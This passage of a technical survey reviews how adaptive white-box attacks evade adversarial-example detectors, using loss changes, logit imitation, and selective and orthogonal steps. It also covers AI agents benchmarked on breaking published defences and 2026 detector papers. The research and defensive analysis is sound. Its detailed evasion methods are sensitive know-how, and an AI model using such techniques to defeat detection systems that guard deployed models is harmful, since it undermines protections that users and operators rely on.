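By 2020 most designers had taken the advice to attack their own defences. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* they chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, usually leaving little or no protection. The designers of twelve confirmed the results.

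Five of these defences reject suspicious inputs, and their designers had tested at least four of them against an attack that took the defence into account. Tramèr and colleagues made stronger attacks with existing techniques, mostly by changing the loss that the attacker minimises.

### The Odds Are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed adding random noise to a picture and observing the logits. They assumed that noise barely changes the logits of a natural picture but changes those of an adversarial example a great deal. The detector takes the class that the classifier chose and computes its lead over each other class, meaning the difference between the two logits. It then computes

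drop = lead without noise − average lead over many noisy copies

and rejects the picture if the drop for any class exceeds a threshold. The numbers below are invented. They show the lead of "dog" over "cat" for a natural picture of a dog and for four altered pictures of a cat, with a threshold of 2.

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dog | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Accepted |
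| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 25 | 15 | Rejected |
| Closest adversarial example | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Rejected |
| Projected gradient descent, averaged over noise | 40 | 34 | 6 | Rejected |
| Logits copied from a natural dog | 6 | 5.2 | 0.8 | Accepted |

Projected gradient descent produces examples that the model misclassifies with too much confidence. Its loss keeps improving as the wrong class's score moves further ahead of the others, and a very large lead can shrink more when noise is added. An attack that looks for the closest adversarial example produces too small a lead, so a little noise restores the original label.

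Roth and colleagues tested both kinds of attack. They also tried projected gradient descent with the gradient averaged over many noisy copies, much as Carlini and Wagner had done against dropout. Averaging makes the lead more robust to noise but doesn't stop it from growing abnormally large. They reported that the detector caught 71.4 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

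Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an adversarial example should be about as confident as a natural picture and about as resistant to noise. They picked a natural picture s from another class and searched within the budget for the altered picture x′ that minimises

‖z(x′) − z(s)‖²

where z is the list of all the logits. The attacker no longer asks for the largest possible lead for "dog", only for the logits of an ordinary dog. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17 per cent of the examples. A more expensive version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies per picture, caught only 10 per cent. It makes more comparisons, so each one has to be more lenient to keep the same false positive rate.

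When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this new loss over noise, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples but still rejected some natural images. Averaging had failed for Roth and colleagues because they had applied it to the wrong loss. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently presented a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

Roth and colleagues had also derived conditions under which their test is guaranteed to work. The successful attack shows that an attacker can find adversarial examples for which those conditions fail, but it doesn't contradict the mathematics.

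### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

Shengyuan Hu and colleagues based the detector in their 2019 paper, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, on two observations about natural pictures. Random noise rarely changes their label, and a gradient attack can change it within a few steps. The detector therefore rejects a picture if noise shifts the class probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack run by the defender needs too many steps to change the label.

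This seems to leave an attacker no way to evade the detector, because an adversarial example just over the boundary is a few steps from another class but doesn't withstand noise, and one classified with very high confidence withstands noise but is many steps from any other class.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector with a loss that summed four terms. One rewarded a wrong label, another rewarded stability under noise, and the other two rewarded images whose label a single gradient step could change. Only the wrong-label term had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this term dominated the sum, leaving the others with little effect on the image.

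They also noticed that, in the published results, projected gradient descent at a distortion of 0.1 succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time with the usual loss based on probabilities and over 32 per cent with a loss based on logits. The two normally differ by a few percentage points. They found the cause in the code, which moved pixels in proportion to the gradient, whereas the standard attack for an L-infinity budget uses only the gradient's signs. Without the signs, the tiny gradients that a probability-based loss gives for a confident classifier hardly change the picture. Hu and colleagues replied that they had left out the signs deliberately. The detector uses the same procedure to count steps, and Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with the signs.

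Their own attack does without a combined loss. It makes a confident adversarial example x′ in the ordinary way and then considers the pictures on the straight line between it and the original x:

x(α) = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x

At α = 1 the picture is the confident example, and at α = 0 it is the original. If a picture on the line withstands noise but is too many steps from another class, the attacker lowers α to move towards the boundary. If it is close to another class but doesn't withstand noise, the attacker raises α. (The paper's description swaps these two changes, which doesn't fit its own formula.) Suppose that α = 1 fails the step test and α = 0.5 fails the noise test. The attacker then tries 0.75 and stops if that picture passes both tests.

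Tramèr and colleagues had first tried 1,000 values of α for each picture. This took several minutes, because the detector runs its own attack on every input, and the search sometimes missed a solution where α was below 10⁻⁴. Halving the interval fourteen times is enough to reach that precision. The final attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 and below 1 per cent on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples. Hu and colleagues had assumed that no adversarial example could pass both tests, but many can, and their own attack had failed to find them.

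### Imitating a natural picture's inner values

Copying logits works against more than one detector. Suppose a detector computes its score from the values φ(x) in some layer of the classifier. If an altered picture x′ has the same values in that layer as a natural picture s, so that φ(x′) = φ(s), then the detector must give both pictures the same score, whatever formula it uses, and the later layers of the classifier must give them the same label. An attacker can therefore try to fool both the classifier and the detector by minimizing one loss, ‖φ(x′) − φ(s)‖², without computing a gradient through the detector. In practice the match is only approximate, so a detector that is very sensitive to small differences may still catch some examples.

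A defence by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma combines three networks, random draws and four separate scores for each class, and rejects pictures whose class probabilities look unusual. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the detector's measure of unusualness directly, which was slow and didn't work. They then found an easier attack on the CIFAR-10 version, which begins by passing each picture through layers of an existing network. They altered pictures so that the output of those layers matched that of a natural picture from another class, which fooled the classifier and the detector every time.

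On MNIST, each adversarial digit worked about 90 per cent of the time. The failures came from the random draws, which also made the classifier mislabel unaltered digits in 5 to 10 per cent of attempts. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the draws, the classifier's accuracy did not change and an attack succeeded every time.

Imitation does not directly help against a detector that takes the pixels themselves as input, because the attacker cannot copy all of another picture's pixels with a small perturbation. Earlier research had also found that the logits of adversarially trained classifiers are hard to copy. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well Roth's test would work with such a classifier.

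### When two goals compete

When attackers can't use imitation, they usually have to combine a loss for the classifier with a loss for the detector, which is easy to do badly. A speech detector published by Yang and colleagues in 2019 is an example. It transcribes a whole recording and a shorter piece from the beginning, and rejects the recording if the two transcripts disagree. The designers had tried an attack that targeted both transcripts, with a single weight for both losses.

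That attack sometimes failed even with unlimited distortion, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that it contained an error. They couldn't check because the designers hadn't released its code. In the version Tramèr and colleagues wrote, the attacker pushes the short transcript towards the beginning of the *target* sentence. Pushing it towards the beginning of the system's current transcript would make the losses conflict, because that transcript is still changing. The new attack always succeeded, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, compared with 41 without the detector.

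The defence that Tramèr and colleagues respected most also had the subtlest fault in its test. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde trained one detector for each class, using adversarial examples. If the classifier labels a picture "dog", the dog detector accepts it only if its score is high enough. Their own attack on the defence first got a wrong label and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. But if the classifier answers "dog" and the truck detector has the highest score, the attack keeps raising the truck score, which does nothing to get the picture accepted.

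Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class, perturbed the image until the classifier gave it that label, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30 to 11 per cent. In a version that uses the detectors themselves as the classifier, it fell from 55 to 37 per cent. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered the figures by only one more percentage point, so the defence still gave some protection, though less than ordinary adversarial training.

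### Wasting the budget

Bryniarski and colleagues developed a general remedy for this fault in 2021. The usual attack on a classifier and a detector minimises a weighted sum

L(x′) + λ · d(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss for the target class, d is the detector's score and λ is a weight. The attacker needs a wrong label *and* a detector score below the threshold, but the sum allows a surplus on one goal to make up for a failure on the other.

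Suppose that each goal is met when its number is below zero, and that λ = 1. The numbers are again invented.

| Picture | Classifier loss | Detector score | Sum | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −3.0 | −2.4 | No |
| B | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | Yes |

The search ranks picture A, which the classifier still labels correctly, above picture B, which meets both goals. The attacker has used part of the distortion budget to make A look far more natural than it needs to. Bryniarski and colleagues call this *perturbation waste*. With a weight of λ = 0.1, the sums would be 0.3 and −0.24, and the search would rank B first. But the attacker doesn't know the right weight in advance. It may differ between pictures and even change during a single search.

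An attack on a classifier alone avoids the difficulty because clipping keeps the perturbation within the budget, so the only goal is the wrong label. A detector adds a second condition that clipping can't enforce. Carlini and Wagner's function G had already reduced the wasted optimization effort, because its loss depends on the highest rival entry at each step.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

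The simplest fix is to work on one goal at a time. In the *selective* attack, the attacker checks at each step whether the classifier already gives the target label. If not, the attacker steps down the gradient of the classifier's loss; otherwise, the step follows the gradient of the detector's score downward. This avoids optimizing the label once it is right, and no weight is needed to balance the two goals.

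Steps for one goal can still undo progress on the other. To fool the classifier, the attacker may have to make changes that raise the detector's score, and the next steps then reverse them. The *orthogonal* attack removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. Write ∇L for the gradient of the classifier's loss and ∇d for the gradient of the detector's score. The attacker moves against

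∇L − ( (∇L · ∇d) / ‖∇d‖² ) ∇d, while the classifier does not yet give the target label

∇d − ( (∇L · ∇d) / ‖∇L‖² ) ∇L, once it does

A two-pixel image might have a loss gradient ∇L = (3, 1) and a detector gradient ∇d = (−2, 1). Their dot product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, and the squared length of the detector gradient is 5. The component of the loss gradient along the detector gradient is therefore (−5/5) × (−2, 1) = (2, −1), and subtracting it leaves (3, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 2).

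An ordinary step of −0.1 × (3, 1) lowers the loss by about 1.0 but raises the detector's score by about 0.5. A step of −0.1 × (1, 2) lowers the loss by about 0.5 and leaves the detector's score unchanged, because (1, 2) · (−2, 1) = 0.

The printed formula in Bryniarski and colleagues' paper has the projection the wrong way round. Followed literally, it would subtract the detector gradient's component along the loss gradient, (−1.5, −0.5), from the loss gradient and leave (4.5, 1.5). This is 1.5 times the loss gradient, so it would raise the detector's score faster than an ordinary step.

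After the correction, a step against (1, 2) lowers the loss only 71 per cent as much as a step of the same length against (3, 1). If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction would leave nothing and the picture would not change. The detector's score also stays constant only to first order, meaning for steps so short that the gradients hardly change. The attacker also has to use the vector itself. Taking its signs, as the earlier formula for L-infinity budgets does, would turn (1, 2) into (1, 1), and a step against (1, 1) raises the detector's score again.

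### Four more detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tried these attacks on four detectors from leading conferences in security and machine learning.

Shawn Shan and colleagues proposed honeypots, hidden patterns that the defender trains the classifier to react to strongly. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the patterns were sets of small squares. Gradient searches tend to end in perturbations that produce the same values inside the classifier as these patterns do. The detector records the patterns' values and rejects pictures whose values are too similar. Carlini published a partial break of this defense in 2020.

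*Dense-layer analysis*, by Philip Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network on the values that natural and adversarial pictures produce in the classifier's fully connected layers. It is the same kind of detector as the one by Metzen and colleagues.

*Sensitivity inconsistency*, by Jinyu Tian and colleagues, compares the classifier with a second one that first applies a wavelet transform to the picture, separating coarse patterns from fine ones. The designers expected adversarial examples to lie near sharply curved class boundaries, where the two classifiers would tend to disagree.

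*Steganalysis*, by Jiayang Liu and colleagues, counts how often one difference between neighbouring pixels follows another. They preferred ImageNet because small images have too few pixels for reliable counts.

The table gives the share of attacks that reached a randomly chosen target class and got past the detector. The L-infinity budget is 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. The false positive rate is 5 per cent except in the last column, which gives the result for the better of the two attacks at a false positive rate of 50 per cent.

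| Detector | Best attack in designers' tests | Selective steps | Orthogonal steps | At 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37% | 44% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | 54% |

Every attack that Bryniarski and colleagues ran with perturbations of up to about 8/255 succeeded at least 99.6 per cent of the time against detectors set to a 5 per cent false positive rate.

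The last column shows how natural the adversarial examples appeared by each detector's scores. At a false positive rate of 50 per cent, an example that scores like a typical natural picture should get through about half the time. The steganalysis examples got through at about that rate. The honeypot examples got through 93 per cent of the time, which means that the detector scored them as *less* suspicious than most natural pictures.

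These results show that the four methods do not withstand a white-box attacker at these budgets, with a reservation about the steganalysis detector. Bryniarski and colleagues obtained trained models or code for the other three detectors from their designers, and the designers of honeypots and dense-layer analysis confirmed that the examples worked. The team had to rebuild the steganalysis detector, and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. The 98.8 per cent result therefore shows that an attacker can disguise the pixel statistics, but it is weaker evidence about the exact detector that Liu and colleagues published.

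The experiment provides less evidence about why the attacks worked. Neither kind of step was consistently better. Orthogonal steps did less than half as well against dense-layer analysis, but much better against honeypots at the stricter threshold (93 versus 50.5 per cent). Bryniarski and colleagues also compared their results with the designers' attacks, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum, so some of the improvement may come from attacking the detector with more care. They advise against applying the method blindly to future defences.

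### Automating the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen attacks that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all of the defences. AutoAttack, the leading automatic tool of the time, runs four fixed attacks in turn. It only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it did not apply directly to many of the others, including detectors.

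A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the design of such attacks in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They noticed that experts tend to reuse the same components, such as a different loss, an average over random choices, or the removal of a layer that blocks gradients. Their tool searches through combinations of these and tests each on the defence. One of the available losses pushes the input's logits towards those of a natural picture. The tool also includes some outdated attacks, because a weak attack occasionally gets past a detector that would catch a stronger one.

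The tool roughly matched or beat AutoAttack on all 24 defences that Yao and colleagues tried, and on ten of them it found 3.0 to 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples. But it can only combine components that people have already built into it, and Yao and colleagues thought automatic methods could not invent truly new attacks.

AI agents, programs built on language models that write code, run it and revise it, don't have this restriction. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, March 2025 preprint) tested whether such agents could break defences without help. The test contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered pictures within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal value, a much easier goal than the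 near-total failures that Tramèr and colleagues usually achieved.

| Attacker | Published defences broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The teaching versions implement real defences in readable code. Much of the gap between the columns therefore probably comes from the difficulty of working with research software rather than from the ideas behind the defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the preprint's best agent on published defences, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and a successful iterative attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacked.

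The agents also failed partly because they misunderstood the defence. When gradient masking made the search fail, they never found the right fix. In the preprint, they reduced the accuracy of two published defences with detectors, BAARD and MagNet, to near zero, but failed against Hu's detector and honeypots, both of which people had already defeated. The honeypot comparison is unreliable because the benchmark's copy classified only 38 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, while the model that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 87 per cent. Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking one of their copies does not definitively break the original defence, and the same caution should apply to failures to break a copy.

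These scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of 2026. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models now take only months to master tests that were supposed to last for years. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box attacks on language models that beat all of the more than thirty existing methods they were compared with. These attacks contained no fundamentally new idea, but the attacks that defeated the thirteen defences in 2020 had not contained one either.

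The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated combines two ideas. The first is that an attack has to fit the particular defence. The evidence still supports this, since the agents succeeded by reading the code and writing an attack to suit. The second is that only a person can do the fitting, which by 2025 was no longer true for a substantial minority of published defences. The search for adversarial examples had always been automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) observes that algorithms needing little compute, such as projected gradient descent, break these defences far more effectively than any person could. People had supplied the loss for the algorithm to minimise, and agents can now sometimes do this too.

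### Which results reach publication

Published attacks may make detectors seem to fail more often than they do, because researchers who break a defence have a result to publish, while those who try and fail usually have nothing to report. Carlini and colleagues add that the field seldom regards breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen defences at a time. This gives researchers a reason to leave out a defence they could not break.

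Tramèr and colleagues guarded against this by reporting every defence they initially selected, including the one that kept part of its robustness. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample wasn't random. If it had been, breaking all thirteen would show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 79 per cent of such defences can be broken (0.79 to the power 13 is about 0.05). For the five detectors alone, the figure would be only 55 per cent. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain how they chose their four detectors, so breaking all four is weaker evidence about detectors in general.

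Selection also affects which detectors are published. Designers normally publish a detector after their own attack on it has failed, but an attack can fail because it is faulty. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new detectors are robust, and that designers' attacks miss the weakness in 30 per cent of the rest. Then 5 robust detectors and about 28 weak ones pass, so roughly 85 per cent of those published are weak even though every designer tested against an informed attacker. These percentages are invented, but the example shows how most published detectors could later fail even if most designers were careful.

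Benchmarks such as *AutoAdvExBench* reduce the bias because they include both the defences that withstood attack and those that were broken, but they can only include defences that still run. Carlini and colleagues began with 211 suitably varied papers that had public code, and could reproduce the defences from only 46 of them after a few hours' work on each.

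## Experiments with detectors designed for an informed attacker

Designers trained or tuned most of the failed detectors on attacks that targeted only the classifier. A defender can instead train the detector on attacks that target both, and generate new ones as the detector changes. This approach is the strongest case for detection. By late 2026 it had brought measurable progress, though in the most careful test more than half of the successful attacks still went undetected.

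### The training loop

Adversarial training of a detector alternates between two searches. The attacker changes the pictures while the detector's parameters stay fixed, and the defender then changes the parameters while the pictures stay fixed. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, write the defender's problem as

min over φ of the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L_f(x + δ, y) + L_g(x + δ; φ) ]

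Here x is a natural picture with correct label y, δ is the perturbation, ε is the budget and φ stands for the detector's parameters. The first loss, L_f, is large when the classifier mislabels the altered picture, and the second, L_g, is large when the detector accepts it. The attacker raises both losses, but the defender can lower only L_g because the classifier stays fixed.

In each round, the defender takes a batch of natural pictures and attacks each one using the current detector. The defender then mixes the altered pictures with the originals and adjusts φ by a small step so that the detector classifies both kinds more accurately. The formula leaves out the natural pictures, but training needs them because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would have the lowest possible loss.

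Suppose a detector can measure two quantities, both near 0 for natural pictures, and an ordinary attack raises the first to 3 and the second to 1. A detector trained on this attack relies mostly on the first. An informed attacker then finds a perturbation that leaves the first at 0 and raises the second to 2, and the next round of training gives the second more weight. More rounds of attack and training can produce a detector that catches every perturbation that fools the classifier, but only if each of them raises at least one of the two quantities. Otherwise, the detector has to measure something else.

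The defender only approximates the loop's inner maximum, using a gradient search of a few steps. Training may therefore remove the undetected adversarial examples, or it may only make them harder for that search to find, and the training loss falls in both cases. The second outcome is gradient masking, and a designer who tests the detector with a similar search may not notice it.

### Detectors from 2017 to 2024

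Metzen and colleagues proposed such a loop in 2017, but Carlini and Wagner did not test it.

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) describes a network designed for an informed attacker and not trained on attacks. The classifier produces a short list of numbers for each class, called a capsule, which describes how an object of that class appears in the picture. A second network redraws the picture from the predicted class's capsule. The system rejects the picture if the redrawing differs too much from it, if another class's capsule gives a closer redrawing, or if the classifier labels the redrawing differently.

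Their informed attack alternated between fooling the classifier and fooling these checks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 5 per cent false positives, 28.9 per cent of attacks fooled the classifier and went undetected, compared with 97.8 per cent for the noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues. But only 46.8 per cent of the attacks fooled Qin's classifier at all, and about 62 per cent of those got past the detector. The low success rate could mean that the classifier is harder to fool, or that the gradient search works poorly on it. Qin and colleagues did check that the attack levelled off after about 200 steps and always fooled the classifier once the budget exceeded 50/255.

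They also asked people to label undetected attacks with a budget of 16/255 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. When the attacks came from a copy of the network, people labelled 69.7 per cent of them as the attacker's target digit, compared with 14.3 per cent for attacks on an ordinary network. If a "3" now looks like an "8" to people, the classifier is hardly wrong to label it "8". Qin and colleagues call such attacks "deflected". A bypass rate can therefore overstate the harm when the budget is large enough to change what a picture shows. The CIFAR-10 attacks did not reliably resemble their target classes.

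Lapid and colleagues applied the training loop to six detectors, each an ordinary image network with two outputs. After training on attacks against the classifier alone, the detectors caught such attacks almost perfectly. But when the attacker used the orthogonal steps of Bryniarski and colleagues, the average AUC fell to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.00 on SVHN and a 50-class part of ImageNet. An AUC of zero means that the detector rates every adversarial picture as less suspicious than every natural one. Further training on these informed attacks cut the attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 from 84 to 1 per cent, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

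No other white-box result discussed here comes close to this, but there are reasons to doubt it. The attack succeeded up to 17 per cent of the time and generally did better with *smaller* budgets, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. One ImageNet detector also had an AUC of 0.95 against the ordinary attack but 1.00 against the attack designed to evade it, even though an informed attacker can use the ordinary attack.

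After the extra training, the attacker's loss also levelled off within a few steps, orders of magnitude higher than before. Lapid and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but gradient masking would produce the same curve. Their paper also repeats the reversed projection in Bryniarski and colleagues' printed formula. If the code follows that formula, each attack step against the classifier only rescales the classifier's gradient, and the step points backwards when the detector's gradient is large and in the same direction as the classifier's.

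### The November 2026 verifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far published a more careful test in November 2026. Their system uses a fixed classifier f to label the picture and a second classifier, the verifier g, to measure how well the picture supports that label. The verifier starts as a copy of f and then undergoes further training.

If f gives picture x the label ŷ, the rejection score is

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for ŷ)

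The system rejects x if this score reaches the threshold for class ŷ. Suppose f classifies a picture as "dog", the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.15 and "cat" 0.80, and the threshold for "dog" is 0.7. The score is 0.85, so the system rejects the picture. If the attacker raises the probability of "dog" to 0.35, the score falls to 0.65 and the system accepts the picture, even if the verifier still gives "cat" a higher probability.

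To make a training example, the defender picks a wrong label r and takes seven gradient steps within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, looking for the picture u that minimises

ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

The loss ℓ is small when a model gives the stated label a high probability. The first term therefore moves the fixed classifier's prediction towards the wrong label r, and the second moves the verifier's prediction away from the correct label y. The third term, G, makes up to 256 of the classifier's internal values resemble those typical of natural pictures of class r. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call these typical values the class's activation signature and use them only in training.

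The defender then adjusts the verifier to minimise

ℓ(g(x), y) + 1.5 · ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.5 · D(x)

where D measures how far the verifier's probabilities for the natural picture x differ from those of the fixed classifier. The middle term trains the verifier to give the altered picture its *original* label. The verifier is therefore an adversarially trained classifier, and the system turns its disagreement with the fixed classifier into a rejection.

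The main test used 80-step targeted attacks with the same budget, each aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four older kinds of detector in the same way, using each detector's own score. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with thresholds set for about 5 per cent false positives.

| Detector | What it measures | AUC | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A second classifier's support for the label | 0.79 | 57% |
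| Activation classifier | Patterns in the classifier's inner values | 0.03 | 98% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of inner values from those typical of a class | 0.01 | 100% |
| Energy | A combination of all the logits | 0.02 | 99% |
| Maximum probability | The classifier's confidence in its answer | 0.03 | 99% |

The verifier's bypass rate was also 57 per cent on SVHN and 51 per cent on STL-10, a collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10. At a stricter false positive rate of 1 per cent, the verifier detected only 21.5 per cent of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

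Training against informed attacks accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it raised the bypass rate from 53.8 to 99.8 per cent. The activation signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on natural pictures but made detection worse, and removing them lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 57 to 51 per cent.

Two L-infinity attacks that the defender had not used in training gave almost the same bypass rate on CIFAR-10, 57.5 and 57.1 per cent. One adjusts its step size during the search, and the other starts from examples made by AutoAttack. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular step rule. But all three attacks are gradient searches for a joint goal, and the tests didn't include attacks with selective or orthogonal steps. Each rate is also for a single attack, so an attacker who tried all three on every picture could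 do better than 57.5 per cent.

### A larger budget in L2 distance

When Vashagh and Razavi-Far used an attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 96 per cent. The verifier was trained only on L-infinity attacks, so it may have failed because the perturbations were of a different kind. But the L2 budget is also larger. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so the L2 attacker could use every perturbation available to the L-infinity attacker and many others. Spread evenly, an L2 distance of 3.0 changes each value by about 14/255, which people would probably notice.

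The other datasets support this explanation. SVHN pictures are usually the same size as those in CIFAR-10, and the L2 bypass rate there was 95 per cent. On STL-10 it was only 38 per cent, lower than under the L-infinity attack. STL-10 pictures normally have 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of 5.2, so the L2 budget of 3.0 is tighter than the L-infinity budget. An L2 attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1.74 or less would help separate the effect of the distance measure from the effect of budget size.

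### What the verifier costs

On the same natural CIFAR-10 pictures, the verifier labels 85.7 per cent correctly and the fixed classifier 93.4 per cent. Only the fixed classifier's labels are shown to users, so the verifier's lower accuracy doesn't directly affect the labels they see. However, the system rejects 5.55 per cent of natural pictures and has to run every picture through a second network.

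The verifier's lower accuracy also weakens detection. The two classifiers must disagree on at least 7.7 per cent of natural pictures, the difference between their accuracies. Since the system rejects only 5.55 per cent, it must accept some pictures for which the verifier's top label differs from the classifier's. An attacker can exploit this, as in the "dog" example.

These figures also give a rough upper limit on robust accuracy with detection. At least 96.4 per cent of the targeted attacks fooled the classifier, and 57 per cent of those got past the verifier, so at least 55 per cent of attempts fooled both. The classifier labels about 93 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the attack failed on no more than 45 per cent of those, so the limit is about 42 per cent. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier had reached 46 per cent in 2017 with the same budget and no option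 to reject. The verifier system's advantage is that it keeps an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the natural pictures it accepts.

### Other detectors from 2026

Four other detectors proposed in 2026 look for a property that distinguishes adversarial examples, and none is trained against an attacker who targets the detector.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector meant to be reused when the classifier it protects is replaced. The detector summarises the values in four of the classifier's layers and measures how similar the summaries are to one another. When the classifier changes, the defender retrains only the part of the detector that translates the new classifier's values. Across three datasets and four attacks on both the classifier and the detector, the reused detector's average AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for one trained from scratch on the new classifier.

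GraphRectify's AUC was 0.84 against a one-step attack and 0.91 against a 100-step one. A one-step attack doing better than an iterative one is another of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. The attacks also gave fixed and equal weights to the two losses, which can waste much of the distortion budget. In the verifier experiments, detectors that had not trained on informed attacks had an AUC close to zero under an 80-step attack. GraphRectify had no such training either, so its high AUC is more likely due to weak attacks than to an unusually good signal.

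In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) protect vision-language models, which represent pictures and text as lists of numbers called embeddings. They argue that a perturbation pushes a picture's embedding away from the region where those of natural pictures lie. One version of their detector measures the average distance from the embedding to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of natural pictures. Another estimates the local dimension of the data from how the distances to successive neighbours grow.

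The informed attacker in this experiment knows the model and the detection method but not which natural pictures the defender will use for comparison. This attacker adds the detector's score to the loss with a fixed weight. The table shows the AUC on Flickr30k, where the task is to match photographs with captions. The models ALBEF and TCL combine picture and text in an additional network.

| Model | Neighbour distance, unaware attacker | Neighbour distance, informed attacker | Local dimension, unaware attacker | Local dimension, informed attacker |
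|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional version | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the detector "remains robust". That is hard to accept for the neighbour distance, which is no better than guessing on two of the models, or for the result of 0.32. The local dimension did better on another dataset, COCO, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. But in some of these tests the informed attack was easier to detect than the ordinary one. For example, against an attack on ALBEF's combined representation, the AUC on Flickr30k rose from 0.74 to 0.90. These higher figures are weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker could have done better by ignoring the detector.

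*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes another detector for vision-language models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal values using a few features from a long list, here 64 out of 32,768. The defender picks 256 features that respond more strongly to adversarial pictures than to natural ones, and rejects a picture if too many of them are active. A version that combines three layers caught 97 per cent of attacks on pictures from the collection used to choose the features, and 96 per cent on pictures from a different collection.

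The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 2 per cent. In one experiment they chose the features and the threshold on medical images and tested the detector on ordinary photographs. It caught all 100 attacked images with a precision of 81.9 per cent, so it also rejected about 22 of the 100 natural ones. The three attack methods were recent and strong, but they were designed to transfer from other models, and none targeted the detector. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker could fool the model without activating the chosen features.

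*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests batches of pictures, as Grosse and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had done, but replaces their maximum mean discrepancy with two other measures. The first compares how widely the classifier's internal values spread within each batch, and the second compares how those values vary when the defender adds random noise to each picture. A shuffling test combines the two and limits false alarms to 5 per cent of natural batches.

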